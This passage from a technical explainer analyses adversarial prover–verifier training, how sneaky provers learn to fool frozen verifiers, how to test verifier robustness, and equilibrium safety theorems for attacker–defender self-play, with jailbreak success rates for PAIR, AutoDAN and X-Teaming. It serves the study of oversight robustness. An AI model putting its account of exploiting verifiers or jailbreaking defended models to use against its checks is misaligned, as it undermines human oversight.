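| 3 | 40% | 31% | Always B | 60% / 69% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 66% | Always A | 52% / 66% | 0% |

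With equal shares, the collection of past provers approaches the equilibrium, but the verifier still always checks a single place. Even a perfect collection wouldn't help, because every verifier catches half of the flaws against a prover at q = 1/2, so the training loss would be the same for a verifier that nobody can exploit and one that misses every flaw after the prover adapts.

If a sound verifier exists, this type of training makes more sense. Past provers then supply a growing set of errors, and the verifier has to learn to reject all of them. Its success depends on whether that set covers the errors a new prover could find. In the runs of Kirchner and colleagues, the coverage had an obvious gap. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, so a verifier could score well by recognising the sneaky style without checking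 the maths. By the last round, the classifier did no better than chance.

### Who moves last

How to interpret the verifier's final score depends on the order of the training phases. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* trains the translators first and the verifier second in each round, so the run ends on a verifier update. The final verifier has trained on every translator, but no translator has trained against it. In the inspection example, a verifier that has just responded to a prover that always uses B catches 100% of that prover's flaws, but it would catch none after one more prover phase.

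Kirchner and colleagues use the opposite order, so a prover has trained against every verifier. In their main run, they stopped each prover phase when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. A verifier taken from the end of such a phase has a known weakness that no later update has repaired. Equally exploitable verifiers can therefore have excellent or terrible scores at the end of a run, depending on whether the prover or the verifier trained last.

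A better stopping rule is to continue until the prover fails. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* reproduced the method of Kirchner and colleagues as a baseline, and its run ended this way. In round 4, the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's score within eight passes over the data, and the run stopped. The last verifier had therefore withstood a prover trained specifically against it, at least for those eight passes.

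### Freezing the verifier and training a new prover

A team can apply the same idea to any finished verifier. Anil and colleagues froze the verifier's weights, then attacked it by continuing to train the prover, for 500 steps on the toy game, and by directly optimising individual messages to raise the verifier's acceptance score. For comparison, they attacked verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer.

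| Frozen verifier | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, prover trained further | False claims rejected, messages optimised directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy game, adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Image task, adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Both tasks, cooperative training | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns seem to report specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Anil and colleagues label them "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. Their table captions also use the word "specificity", which fits the numbers.

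Cooperative training produces verifiers that accept whatever the prover claims, so the adversarial game clearly improved robustness. The size of the improvement is less certain on the image task, because the same test selected the checkpoint and measured its robustness, and a verifier selected for withstanding one attack will look better against that attack than against others. Optimised messages were also a stronger test there than the retrained prover, since the verifier rejected all of the prover's false claims long before it reached its best result against optimised messages.

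Like any attack on a frozen player, the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. Even with no successes in 1,000 independent attempts, that attacker's success rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and other attackers could succeed more often.

The prover used for the test should be free to move away from the provers used in training. Kirchner and colleagues penalise their provers slightly for moving away from the initial model, as does *Mitigating Legibility Tax*. The verifiers in both papers may therefore have been trained only against attacks that resemble that model's normal output. The test prover should also get the correct answer, as the sneaky translator does in *Mitigating Legibility Tax*, so that it can concentrate on deception without first solving the problem.

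If no sound verifier exists, interpreting the catch rate requires a second measurement. A catch rate of 50% is poor for a task with a sound verifier but optimal in the inspection example. To find out which case applies, one can freeze the provers and train a new verifier against them. If the new verifier also catches only half of the flaws, the original is probably close to the best possible. A much higher catch rate would leave the question open, because the frozen provers may be weak.

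### Comparing the final verifier with the alternatives

The same test can show whether a team should deploy the final verifier, an earlier checkpoint or a mixture of several. A fair comparison needs the following steps:

1. Choose the candidates in advance, for example the final verifier, the verifier from each earlier round, and an even mixture of them.
2. Set each candidate's threshold so that all of them accept the same share of correct answers.
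3. Train a new prover against each candidate, with the same starting weights, budget and number of random seeds. When attacking the mixture, draw a verifier for each attempt and don't reveal which one it was.
4. Measure the share of wrong answers accepted on new questions, and use the result for the most successful prover.
5. If the results determine which candidate to deploy, measure that candidate again with a different kind of attack.

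The second step matters because a verifier that rejects everything is impossible to fool. The mixture's protection also depends on keeping the draw secret and limiting retries, so the test should allow as many attempts as a real prover would have.

Testing the candidate verifiers against provers saved from the run can fail, even though it avoids the heavy compute of training new provers. The inspection example shows why. The table uses the verifiers from rounds 0 to 4 and the equal-share collection of provers that the round 4 verifier trained on.

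| Candidate | Caught, saved provers | Caught, new prover trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Final verifier (round 4, always A) | 52% | 0% |
| Earlier verifier (round 3, always B) | 48% | 0% |
| Even mixture of rounds 3 and 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Even mixture of rounds 0 to 4 | 50% | 40% |

All four candidates look alike against the saved provers. The mixture of all five verifiers does worse than the mixture of two because it includes "always A" three times and "always B" only twice.

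Kirchner and colleagues made part of this comparison by training new sneaky-only provers against the verifiers from five successive rounds, using three different rewards. They counted the training steps each prover needed to find an exploit, and this number generally rose from round to round. Two of the three attacks could still exploit verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. The results favour the final verifier over earlier ones, but the comparison covers only single verifiers. It also measures how many steps an attack takes rather than whether it eventually succeeds, so two verifiers that fall after 2,000 and 6,000 steps may be equally exploitable by an attacker who can train for long enough.

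Verifiers from later rounds are not always harder to beat. When Kirchner and colleagues changed the prover's reward to put the assigned role ahead of convincingness, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to beat the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number didn't start rising again until round 5. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles under this reward, which taught the verifier little about correctness.

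### Safety theorems that hold at equilibrium

Two methods from 2026 train a language model to refuse harmful requests by playing it against an attacker, and both come with a theorem about equilibrium. Like a verifier, the defending model has to recognise deceptive inputs that an opponent keeps changing.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request and the defender answers it. The exchange receives a reward between −1 and 1, which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises. They assume that a plain refusal earns exactly zero. Their theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reward is at least zero for every prompt, which they define as safe.

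The result follows from the saddle-point inequalities. A defender that always refuses earns zero against any attacker, so the value of the game is at least zero. At equilibrium, no prompt gives the defender an expected reward below the value, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that did.

Near an equilibrium, where the duality gap of the current pair is at most ε, the same argument shows that the defender's expected reward is at least −ε on every prompt. If a harmful answer earns −1 and a safe one earns s, the probability of a harmful answer is at most (s + ε)/(1 + s). With ε = 0.05, this bound is 5% if safe answers earn 0 and 52.5% if they earn 1. In the second case, the bound is still 50% at an exact equilibrium. The guarantee is weak for prompts where the defender could earn a high reward, because good answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

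*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a stronger kind of equilibrium, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never uses. If a refusal always earns at least zero, an optimal defender never gives an answer that earns less. The guarantee therefore covers each answer rather than the average. It also weakens more gradually when the defender is only nearly optimal. If the defender's expected reward is within ε of the best possible on every prompt, it gives answers that earn −1 with probability at most ε.

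That proof relies only on the defender responding optimally to every prompt, so in theory the attacker is needed only to find prompts on which the defender is not yet optimal. During training, the defender improves on the prompts that the current attacker writes, and the theorem does not cover other prompts. According to Wen and colleagues, computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models.

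In this game, unlike the inspection example, the defender can play safely without randomising, by refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. The final model could be at equilibrium if it can recognise harmful requests in any disguise. Circling becomes a concern if it can't, for example if learning to spot one disguise makes it forget another.

The training rewards must also match the theorem's definition of safety. Both methods add a term for avoiding harm, worth plus or minus h, to a term for refusing exactly when appropriate, worth plus or minus r. Refusing a harmless request earns h − r, and answering a harmless-looking request harmfully earns r − h. So h must be greater than r for every refusal to earn at least zero and every harmful answer to earn less than zero. Both methods also add rewards that are not zero-sum, such as one for correct formatting.

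Neither released model is an average. Liu and colleagues update a single shared set of weights throughout training. Wen and colleagues train the defender and attacker in alternating phases, defender first, and return the last pair. Their final attacker has therefore been trained against the final defender, but the defender has not been trained further in response.

Wen and colleagues come closest to testing whether their run reached an equilibrium. They paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, the defenders quickly adapted, and the results settled, which they interpret as reaching an equilibrium. But this comparison uses saved opponents, like the one in the inspection table above, and the results would also settle if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks.

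Attacks from outside the training run still succeed often. The table gives the success rates of three automated attacks on Qwen2.5-7B before and after each method. PAIR and AutoDAN search for a prompt that works, while X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. The two studies used different settings, so their columns are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Liu and colleagues: before | After | Wen and colleagues: before | After |
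|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 85.4% |

Both methods made the model safer, but neither final model is close to the behaviour the theorems describe. For X-Teaming, Wen and colleagues count a request as broken if any of ten attack strategies works. Individual attempts succeeded 43.0% of the time after training, down from 50.7%, but an attacker that can try several strategies still breaks most requests.

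Robustness figures also need a check on how often the model refuses harmless requests. Wen and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning on unmodified harmful prompts, without an attacker. On one set of disguised harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the defender trained without an attacker and 19.8% of the time against the one trained with the full method. However, the defender trained without an attacker complied with only 49.6% of harmless requests phrased to look suspicious, compared with 96.8% for the full method.

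For a zero-sum game, the theorem of Liu and colleagues also applies to a mixture of past defenders. On every prompt, the mixture's expected reward is at least the negative of the duality gap of the two players' mixtures, even if the last defender is far from an equilibrium. As described earlier for mixtures of verifiers, the gap is small only if both players had low regret, and the guarantee covers a single attempt against a defender drawn in secret.
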